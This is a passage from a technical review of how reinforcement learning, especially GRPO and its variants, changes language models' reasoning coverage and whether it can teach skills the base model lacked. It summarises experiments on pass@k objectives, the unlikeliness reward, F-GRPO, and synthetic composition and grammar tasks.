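A response can go in different directions at many points besides the opening. At most positions, though, the next token is nearly settled, so the entropy is close to zero. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Shenzhi Wang, Yu and colleagues studied the high-entropy positions, often called forking tokens, where several continuations are plausible. They found that reinforcement learning worked as well or better when it updated the model only on those tokens.

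This shows which tokens carry the useful training signal, and that they occur throughout the response, but it is less informative about which behaviour changes. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update at one branching point can alter predictions elsewhere. High entropy can also reflect either a choice of method, such as induction or contradiction, or an uncertain calculation, such as whether 17 × 24 is 408 or 418. Training changes access in the first case and improves execution in the second.

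### Looking inside the model

The experiments so far used the text a model writes and the probabilities it gives to tokens. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead studied the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity at one layer as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. People can often match a feature to a recognisable kind of text.

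Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, so Du and colleagues trained a single one on activity from the base model and all its later checkpoints. They followed their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, through 600 steps of GRPO. Most of the change was in about ten features close to the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to step breaks, the edges of formulas and arithmetic operators. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting words. Du and colleagues describe this as a change in formatting and layout, although more activity on arithmetic operators might also mean more calculation. The dictionary leaves about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, so it could miss other changes.

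To separate formatting from reasoning, the researchers scored each response twice, once requiring the answer to be in the tags that earned rewards in training and once accepting it in any form. They also added the strengthened features directly to the base model's activations, without training it.

| Model | Right, in the required tags (%) | Right, in any form (%) | Used the tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
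| Base | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Base with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Training more than tripled the score under the strict rule but added three points under the lenient rule, well within the margin of error. Adding the features at the best of the four strengths tried had much the same effect as training. This short run therefore mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find.

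Arithmetic depended on a different set of features. When Du and colleagues removed them from the trained model, its lenient score fell from 36% to 24% on GSM8K and from 21% to 12% on MATH-500, while removing a set of formatting features changed almost nothing. Without the arithmetic features, the model still wrote orderly steps but got the numbers wrong, and its scores on tests of logic and general knowledge hardly changed. Unlike the formatting features, the arithmetic ones could not just be switched on in the base model, where forcing them to be active recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. They stayed active throughout the trained model's responses but faded during the base model's, which suggests that training helped the model keep a calculation going. The removal tests gave clear results at 1.5 billion parameters but were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion.

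Du and colleagues then tested whether the base model could already solve the newly solved problems. They used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and selected the 29 GSM8K problems that it failed before training but solved afterwards, using greedy decoding both times. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
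| Problems solved by the base model (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

All 29 problems were within the base model's reach. But these are grade-school problems, selected because one greedy response had failed, and the base model already solved them in almost a quarter of its samples. Even among similar problems, 29 successes out of 29 are consistent with up to about 10% being out of reach. The result is good evidence of greater consistency on easy problems, but we can conclude little from it about hard ones.

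With longer training, formatting accounted for less of the improvement and reasoning for more. About 86% of the growth in the strengthened features came in the first 50 steps. Growth then appeared to level off because the learning rate was shrinking. When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the lenient score reached 41%, compared with 30% for the base model. By then the model used the required tags 98% of the time, so better formatting could add almost nothing more.

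## Is the loss of coverage caused by the training objective?

After reinforcement learning, a model can often still complete solutions that it no longer begins on its own. If GRPO's way of assigning credit made the model stop producing those solutions, a different way should preserve more of them. Researchers have tried several changes, each of which also tests this explanation for the narrowing.

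### Rare proofs that GRPO neglects

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied formal theorem proving. The model writes proofs in the language Lean, and a program checks every step, so a proof can't be right by luck. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write proofs, and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly raised pass@k for k up to 16. At the largest values of k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

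They then checked which correct proofs the training had reinforced. For each of the first 800 training theorems, they ranked the 32 attempts by probability under the starting model and recorded whether each correct proof had become more probable. Likely proofs generally gained probability more often than unlikely ones, and the least likely correct proofs almost never gained any. He and colleagues call this rank bias.

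Rank bias matters most when the number of attempts is large. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more probable. For a theorem that the model already proves half the time, pass@512 barely changes because it is already almost 100%. For a theorem that the model proves once in 512 attempts on average, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, although pass@1 rises only from 0.20% to 0.23%. To raise pass@k, training has to reinforce solutions with a probability of around 1/k.

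GRPO's formula does not contain this bias. Making a proof 20% more probable adds the same amount to the objective whether the proof is rare or common. He et al. suspect that the optimiser causes the bias. This is consistent with the simplified model described earlier, in which a common response's score rises faster than a rare one's when both receive the same reward.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for correct proofs that the model already finds likely:

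rᵢ = Rᵢ × ( 1 − β (G − rankᵢ)/G )

Here Rᵢ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the number of attempts, and rank runs from 1 for the most probable attempt to G for the least. He et al. set β to 0.25. If only the most and least probable attempts in a group of eight are correct, the most probable gets a reward of 0.78 and the least probable gets 1. Their advantages are +1.43 and +2.00, whereas ordinary GRPO would give both +1.73.

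Training can make a correct proof less likely, although He et al. say that correctness still decides whether an attempt becomes more or less likely. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct, about a dozen of the most probable correct proofs receive less than the group's average reward, so training lowers their probability. This may partly explain why the number of distinct proofs fell early in one run and then recovered.

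They also tried taking several optimisation steps on each batch. After the first steps, clipping stops further increases in the probability of common proofs, so the later steps raise the probability of rare ones. The table shows how many training theorems each version proved. Each theorem came up only once, so the model had not trained on it before trying to prove it.

| Training | Theorems proved in 32 attempts, out of 9,600 |
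|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline in pass@k at large k, but it did not substantially improve on the starting model, and training still did not reinforce rare proofs. The unlikeliness reward improved pass@k at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2.

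A larger run with the reward and two passes raised pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8% on the held-out theorems, and from 49.2% to 50.6% on the standard miniF2F test. DeepSeek's GRPO-trained version of the model scored 87.5% on the held-out theorems and 51.2% on miniF2F. DeepSeek has not released its training theorems, so some may be in the held-out set. But the miniF2F result suggests that ordinary GRPO can also raise coverage at 128 attempts.

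### The gradient of pass@k

Another approach is to train for pass@k itself. For one problem with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. The derivative of this with respect to p is k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹, so the chain rule gives

∇ pass@k = k (1−p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The factor (1−p)ᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more success makes a difference.

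With k = 8, the multiplier k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹ is 5.59 for a problem with p = 0.05 and 0.0001 for one with p = 0.8. Training for pass@8 therefore gives the harder problem about 55,000 times as much weight as the easier one, whereas training for pass@1 uses a multiplier of 1 for both.

For any single problem, however, this gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1. Unlike the unlikeliness reward, it does not give more weight to a rare correct solution than to a common one. It can protect coverage only by shifting training effort away from problems the model already mostly solves and towards others. It also can't help with a problem whose rollouts are all wrong.

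*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) estimates this gradient from n rollouts. Before a noise-reduction step, each correct rollout gets a reward of k/n. Each wrong one gets k/n times the probability that k − 1 rollouts drawn at random from the others include at least one correct rollout. With eight rollouts and k = 4, a correct rollout always gets 0.5, while a wrong one gets 0.21 if one rollout in the group is correct and 0.49 if four are. When four are correct, the rewards for right and wrong answers are almost equal, so the problem has little effect on the update.

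Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, modify GRPO instead. They combine rollouts into sets of k, give a set a reward of 1 if any member is correct, and calculate advantages by comparing sets. A closed-form formula averages over all possible sets, which removes the randomness of sampling them. With 32 rollouts, the total size of GRPO's advantages is greatest when 16 are correct. Chen and colleagues report that the peak for their k = 8 version is at 25% correct, or 8 of the 32 rollouts, but their formula gives that peak for k = 4 and a peak at four or five correct rollouts for k = 8.

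This method can reward a wrong response if it is in the same set as a correct one. Those rewards do not explain the method's success, since randomly flipping the rewards of 10% to 50% of wrong responses made the model worse.

### One family of objectives

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) show in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that these methods differ mainly in how they weight problems. With large groups, and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, each method raises the average of some function F(p) and weights ∇p by the function's slope, F′(p). Conversely, one can choose F and obtain a matching method by multiplying GRPO's advantages by F′(p)√(p(1−p)).

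| Method | Function it raises | Weight at p = 0.05 divided by weight at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin(√p) | 1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, k = 8 | ¼ arcsin(√pass@8) | 185 |
| Direct training for pass@8 | pass@8 | 55,000 |

GRPO already weights some problems slightly more than others, and pass@k training does the same to an extreme degree. If changing these weights improves coverage, part of the coverage loss under GRPO must come from how it weights problems.

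### What training for pass@k achieves

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with 16 rollouts per problem. The table compares the models' scores on held-out problems, in per cent, after training for pass@1 and after training for pass@8. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from examples. Walder and Karkhanis used only its easier public puzzles.

| Model and test | Trained for pass@1: pass@1 | Trained for pass@1: pass@16 | Trained for pass@8: pass@1 | Trained for pass@8: pass@16 |
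|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, HumanEval | 37.7 | 61.0 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, HumanEval | 67.4 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and code, the new objective lowers pass@1 by two to four points and raises pass@16 by five to eleven points. In a run on MATH, starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps avoided the drop in pass@1.

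On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, ordinary training stalled, and Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at any point in the run. With the pass@8 objective, it solved 84%, and its pass@1 was also far higher. Narrowing can therefore hurt accuracy as well, by ending the search before the model has found much to learn from. Walder and Karkhanis give no scores for the base models, so their results can't show whether either kind of training extended what those models could already solve.

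In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started with an average pass@8 of 54.9% over four sets of competition problems. Ordinary training raised this to 57.6% and pass@k training to 60.9%, with a pass@1 of about 29% in both cases. A round of ordinary training after the pass@k training raised pass@1 to 31.4% but lowered pass@8 to 58.6%. Eight attempts are too few to show whether the starting model would catch up if given more.

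The contrast was sharper in the maze task. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 13.9% of mazes on one attempt and only 14.4% on repeated attempts. After pass@k training, it solved 47.7% on one attempt and 65.0% on repeated attempts.

### Group size and F-GRPO

Plyusov and colleagues attribute part of the loss to group size. Groups of moderate size often provide a training signal but miss rare correct solutions, according to the formula given earlier. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, with groups of 2 to 32 rollouts.

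Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − p̂)^γ, where p̂ is the share of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. The factor is 0.94 when one of eight rollouts is correct and 0.35 when seven are. With this factor, a problem at p = 0.05 gets 4 times the weight of one at p = 0.8, compared with 1.8 times under GRPO. If γ is 1, F-GRPO matches a method that Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse. They show that this method adds √(p(1−p)) to a GRPO-like objective. The added term is largest at p = 0.5, so it discourages the model from becoming completely certain.

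The table averages results over six mathematics tests and three others covering instruction-following, logic puzzles and science questions. The figures are percentages, and the number in brackets is the group size.

| Training | Mathematics: pass@1 | Mathematics: pass@256 | Other tests: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO (2) | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO (8) | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
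| GRPO (32) | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate (8) | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty (8) | 37.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| Unlikeliness reward (8) | 37.1 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
| F-GRPO (8) | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

Coverage in mathematics is lowest with groups of eight rollouts and higher with smaller or larger groups, as expected from the formula. F-GRPO with eight rollouts has about the same coverage in mathematics as GRPO with 32.

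F-GRPO shrinks the advantages, which makes updates smaller overall. As a control, Plyusov and colleagues reduced GRPO's learning rate to match. This alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO added to coverage in mathematics, but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points it added on the other tests. Much of the loss in mathematics thus came from the overall size of the updates, while how GRPO distributed them mattered more elsewhere. The KL penalty also helped in mathematics, although Yue and colleagues had found that a small one greatly lowered coverage in their run.

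In a separate maze experiment, Plyusov and colleagues accepted only one path per maze as correct. Across group sizes, pass@256 was between 67% and 77% with GRPO and between 76% and 97% with F-GRPO at γ = 0.5. Since no maze had alternative solutions to drop, GRPO must have lost coverage by leaving some mazes unsolved in 256 attempts while improving on others. Reweighting problems can prevent this kind of loss.

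### Adjusting the temperature for each problem

Oh and colleagues keep the objective unchanged and alter how the model samples during training. Their method, posterior-tempered group sampling, uses a higher temperature on problems the model tends to fail and a lower one on those it tends to solve.

1. For each problem, the method keeps a running count of successes and failures, in which older results gradually fade.
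2. The counts define a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is. The method draws an estimate p̂ from it at random.
3. It compares p̂ with a target rate q, which rises from 0.25 to 0.5 over the run, and sets the temperature to τʰ. The exponent h is (q − p̂)/q if p̂ is at or below the target and (q − p̂)/(1 − q) if it is above.
4. The model writes its next group of rollouts at that temperature, and PPO or GRPO updates it as usual.

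With τ = 1.5 and a target of 0.5, a problem with an estimated success rate of 10% gets a temperature of 1.38, and one at 90% gets 0.72. Oh and colleagues applied the method to the Sokoban and FrozenLake games, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@128, in per cent.

| Game | Before training | PPO | PPO with adjusted temperature | GRPO | GRPO with adjusted temperature |
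|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 20.7 / 76.6 | 46.5 / 55.0 | 61.1 / 69.7 | 36.5 / 55.3 | 39.1 / 72.5 |
| FrozenLake | 26.3 / 89.1 | 63.7 / 74.1 | 65.0 / 80.0 | 63.4 / 77.8 | 67.3 / 81.2 |

The adjustment recovered 68% to 81% of the lost coverage on Sokoban and 30% to 39% on FrozenLake, and accuracy rose in every case. Since the rule for assigning credit stayed the same, a good part of the loss must have depended on which rollouts the model was trained on. But no version recovered all of the starting model's coverage.

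### Teaching a second method

*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) tries to preserve variety more directly. When the model solves a training problem reliably, the method shows it one of its solutions and prompts it for a genuinely different one. A separate language model checks that the new solution is sound and distinct. The original model then trains on both the new solution and a short one of its own.

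The test used Qwen3.5-2B and 1,000 hard MATH problems. On MATH, the method produced 0.25 more distinct correct solution methods per problem than GRPO, as counted by a language model, but coverage did not improve. Its best pass@16 was 89.8%, compared with 91.0% for GRPO, and its pass@1 was much lower (55.5% against 69.7% at step 6,000). A version that began with 5,000 steps of ordinary GRPO reached 46.0% on harder Omni-MATH problems, compared with GRPO's best of 41.3%. However, these scores come from the checkpoints that did best on the test itself, and the score fluctuated afterwards.

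### Do these methods exceed the base model's coverage?

Models trained with the new objectives did not exceed the base model in the two games, but some did in mathematics. Plyusov and colleagues also applied their weighting to CISPO, a method related to GRPO, and reached a pass@256 of 76.8% in mathematics, six points above the base model. But CISPO without the weighting reached 73.2%, and GRPO with groups of two reached 75.0%, so a new objective was not needed to exceed the base. On the three other tests, none of their trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B matched the base model's 70.7%. The best result was 68.3%, from a competing method called differential smoothing.

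The gains in mathematics are also less certain than they look, because the tests check only final answers, which a model can get right by luck. Two of the six tests also have just 30 problems each, so one more solved problem on either raises the average by more than half a point. Lucky answers don't affect the theorem-proving results, but there too a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved more problems than its starting model when each had 128 attempts. Even where coverage rose, training may only have made the base model's rare solutions more common.

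Altered objectives therefore mostly reduce a loss of coverage that ordinary training causes. GRPO's method of assigning credit, the learning rate, the group size and the sampling temperature all contribute to that loss. Rewarding correct answers does not by itself force a model to lose coverage.

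## Can reinforcement learning teach a skill the base model lacks?

A training method can preserve every solution the base model had without adding new ones. Ordinary mathematics problems are a poor test of whether training adds solutions, because nobody knows everything in the model's pretraining data.

In an invented task, the experimenter can teach the model two operations and withhold every example that combines them. The experimenter can also make the answers too varied to guess and use a program to check each intermediate step.

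### How better steps can add up to a new solution

Small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a long solution. If the steps succeed independently, raising each step's success rate from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of a 50-step solution from about 0.5% to about 60%.

Whether this is greater consistency or a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

| Steps | Success at 90% per step | Success at 99% per step | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts at 90% per step |
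|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 100 | one in 38,000 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 200 | one in 1.4 billion | 13% | less than one in a million |

The base model would almost certainly solve the 50-step problem within 1,024 attempts, so training has made it more consistent there. The same improvement in each step counts as a new ability on the 200-step problem, because the base model could not have solved that problem with any feasible amount of sampling.

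The argument assumes that the model can already choose the right steps and use the result of each in the next. If it does both with probability c, and gets each of n steps right with probability q, its success rate is c × qⁿ. So it matters whether training can raise c as well as q.

### Composing functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented a task to test this. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for instance by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

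In the first stage, the model wrote worked solutions while it could see the functions' definitions. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function does. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names, in problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), and earned a reward only for the right final string. The tests used compositions of functions left out of this second stage, nested up to six deep.

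| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions (%) | Accuracy on three functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |

Practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions required no further skill, the model should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It did far worse, so it probably lacked a way to chain the functions.

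Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught the model to combine functions, a skill the base model lacked, and the skill carried over to longer chains than any in training. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. However, the skill weakened as the chains got longer. A score of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four if accuracy per function stayed the same.

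Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct solutions, did much worse on the same pairs, so imitating correct compositions was not enough here.

The skill also carried over to the Countdown number puzzle. A model that had learned the puzzle's basic skills, but had practised composition only on strings, solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. Failures from ignoring the nesting or misreading how the functions fit together also became much rarer, and 55% of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

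With a starting accuracy of 5% on three functions, the model could already solve some of these problems through repeated sampling. Harder problems give better evidence of new ability, because the starting model's pass@k stayed near zero on them while the trained model's was much higher. On easy problems the two models' pass@k converged, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging over easy and hard problems hides what training adds.

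One objection is that Llama's pretraining data presumably included nested function calls in computer code. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing tendency to compose functions.

### Problems with no successes to learn from

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose problems that the starting model never solved. Their test collection, DELTA, includes puzzles modelled on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language to describe the factories, so no model could have seen a program in it. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

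Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on 742 training puzzles made no progress, because a group of attempts with no success provides no training signal. Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two phases.

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
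2. Starting from a checkpoint of that run, the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

The final model solved all the test puzzles. If the starting model made 128 attempts at each puzzle, it failed all 12,800 times, so we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below about one in 4,300. This is strong evidence that training can produce solutions that the starting model could not find in practice.

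Learning probably continued during the flat phase. At 768 programs per step, 450 steps used about 346,000 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have supplied about 35 correct ones to reinforce. Growth from such a low level is hard to see on a graph. A success rate that starts at 0.01% and doubles every 50 steps reaches 41% after 600 steps but only 0.6% after 300, so someone who stopped the run at step 300 would have concluded that it had failed.

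Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for when a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to generalise. But their model could not solve even the training puzzles before the jump, so the jump resembles grokking mainly in the shape of the learning curve.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised recognising patterns in the tape and then mastered the target family. Another version practised puzzles of similar difficulty that involved reading the colours as binary numbers, and it did not master the target family. The practice evidently has to share parts with the target puzzles. On a harder family, partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed, but no program ever passed them all.

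### Partial credit for a rare answer

Before reinforcement learning, Clay and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make the correct answer to one AIME 2025 problem more or less likely. They then trained each copy with a pass/fail reward or with the partial credit described earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 128 samples.

| Starting model | Before | After pass/fail reward | After partial credit |
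|---|---|---|---|
| Answer made more likely | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unmodified | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Answer made less likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clay and colleagues argue that partial credit can teach new behaviour, citing the unmodified model's rise from 3.9% to 92.2%. They report that the trained model combined separate partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used in fine-tuning. But 3.9% is five correct answers in 128 samples, so the model could already reach the answer, and partial credit made it do so reliably.

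The copy with the suppressed answer is the better test of a missing ability, and it did not produce a correct answer under either reward. Partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, so it did recover some of the intermediate steps.

With the film quotation discussed earlier, partial credit raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.5% to nearly 50%, while a pass/fail reward raised it only to 10%.

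### A language with every rule known

The main experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* used a small model that the researchers pretrained from scratch on data they had generated, so the objection about Llama's pretraining data does not apply. The data came from a grammar with 20 letters and rules that expand a letter into a longer string, such as l into dff, or contract the string back into the letter. Pretraining used random chains of single expansions and contractions.

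During reinforcement learning, the model must contract a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depends on the final letter and the format, not on whether each step is legal. The solution by single contractions fits within the limit in 60% of the training problems and is one or two steps too long in the rest.

The model can save space with shortcuts. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can contract bae directly to a, which the researchers call a macro. Another kind of shortcut carries out two unrelated contractions at once.

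The test problems fall into five groups of 16, ordered from easiest to hardest. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 problems in the easiest group, then 3, 1, 0 and 0 in the others. After GRPO, the model needed only 16 attempts per problem to solve some in the two hardest groups, which went beyond anything in training.

For thousands of updates, successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 updates and overtook single contractions by about 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

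Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. The researchers explain the difference with a formula. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO makes the step more common if

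k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. In a group of eight with four correct, an illegal step might appear in two correct rollouts and three wrong ones. The formula gives 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong rollouts and teaches the model to copy the step from the two correct ones.

During pretraining, the model had to see sustained runs of contractions that it could later compress into macros, as well as the individual rules. The researchers varied the share of contractions in the pretraining data, and when it was low, macros never became common. In a control, they kept the share at a level that had worked but made contractions follow one another less often, and the model again developed few macros.

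### The same effect in a pretrained language model

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which simplified Boolean circuits within a limit of 128 tokens. They replaced the names of the logical operations with unfamiliar symbols and fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in the four groups of longer circuits, with 16 attempts each. A program confirmed that every step in these solutions was valid.

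They also counted how often the trained model correctly applied particular shortcuts where it had the chance. X and Y stand for any expression.

| Shortcut | Needed during training? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

Qwen's pretraining data probably included all four identities in ordinary notation, so this experiment cannot show that the ideas were new to the model. But if reinforcement learning had only drawn out existing knowledge of Boolean algebra, we would expect the last identity to appear too, since it is a standard textbook law. Instead, the model extended what it had practised only to a closely related case.

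### Moving probability between chess moves

Chess allows a different kind of control because a program can list every legal move and measure the probability a model assigns to each. Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with GRPO on puzzles with a single correct line of play.

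They found the probability of each move by averaging over 128 sampled chains of thought. They then compared a 50-million-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning and sorted the changes at each position. Three kinds of change stood out.

- Amplification: the correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
- Tail discovery: the correct move rose from a probability below 5% into the top three.
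- Wrong-mode amplification: the correct move stayed outside the top three, and the model's favourite wrong move became more likely.

Amplification dominated on easy puzzles, while tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification both became more common as the puzzles got harder. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. During reinforcement learning, the correct move rose from a low probability to become the most likely, but another wrong move also kept a large share.

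Sharpening alone fits these changes poorly. Shen and colleagues raised the old move probabilities to a single power, as in the power distribution that Karan and Du sampled from, and looked for the power that came closest to the new probabilities. After 750 steps, the best power was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models. When they fitted a separate power to each position, these powers accounted for about half the difference at the median position, but under 8% in a quarter of positions.

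"Discovery" overstates a rise from just under 5%, because a model that plays the correct move 4% of the time will find it within 16 attempts about half the time. But puzzles can require several correct moves in a row. If three moves each have a probability of 4%, the model plays the full line about once in 15,600 attempts. Raising each to 40% brings that to about once in 16. Moderate changes to single moves can therefore make a full solution much more likely, as in the argument about step reliability.

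For the larger models, pass@16 hardly rose during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly. According to Shen and colleagues, this is because training made correct moves more likely on some puzzles but wrong moves more likely on others. After training, the models also considered more alternatives at each point but didn't look further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

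### Predicting which models can learn

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring, before training, how often the model already produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each component skill when told exactly what to do. The weakest component determines the second score. If both scores are high, reinforcement learning should amplify existing solutions. If the components are reliable but complete solutions are rare, the model may need examples of how to combine the skills, problems that get gradually harder, or partial credit. If a component is missing, the model should learn it first.

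Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models in six ways, then trained each version with 150 GRPO updates. The table shows the pass@64 percentages on 150 new problems before and after GRPO.

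| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

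All nine versions that began with some success improved, but only one of the nine that began with none did. That version, Gemma trained on F and G separately, turned out to have solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. A success rate of roughly one in 20,000 was apparently enough for learning to start, though the test on new problems had not detected it.

The measure of component skills was less useful. The models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations failed almost every isolated test of G, yet used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that this measure has not been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

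### Why some experiments find no new composition

Both Qwen models in Qu's experiment had learned F and G perfectly but still learned nothing from GRPO, whereas Yuan and colleagues' Llama learned to compose. *Select and Improve* reports a similar contrast on chains of small algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the models' skill to chains of three to five problems when fine-tuning had included two-problem chains, but it brought no improvement on chains when fine-tuning had included only single problems.

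Starting success rates may explain much of this difference. Llama already solved about 5% of three-function problems when reinforcement learning began, while Qu's Qwen models never solved a combination. A larger model with more experience of code may occasionally compose functions without any examples.

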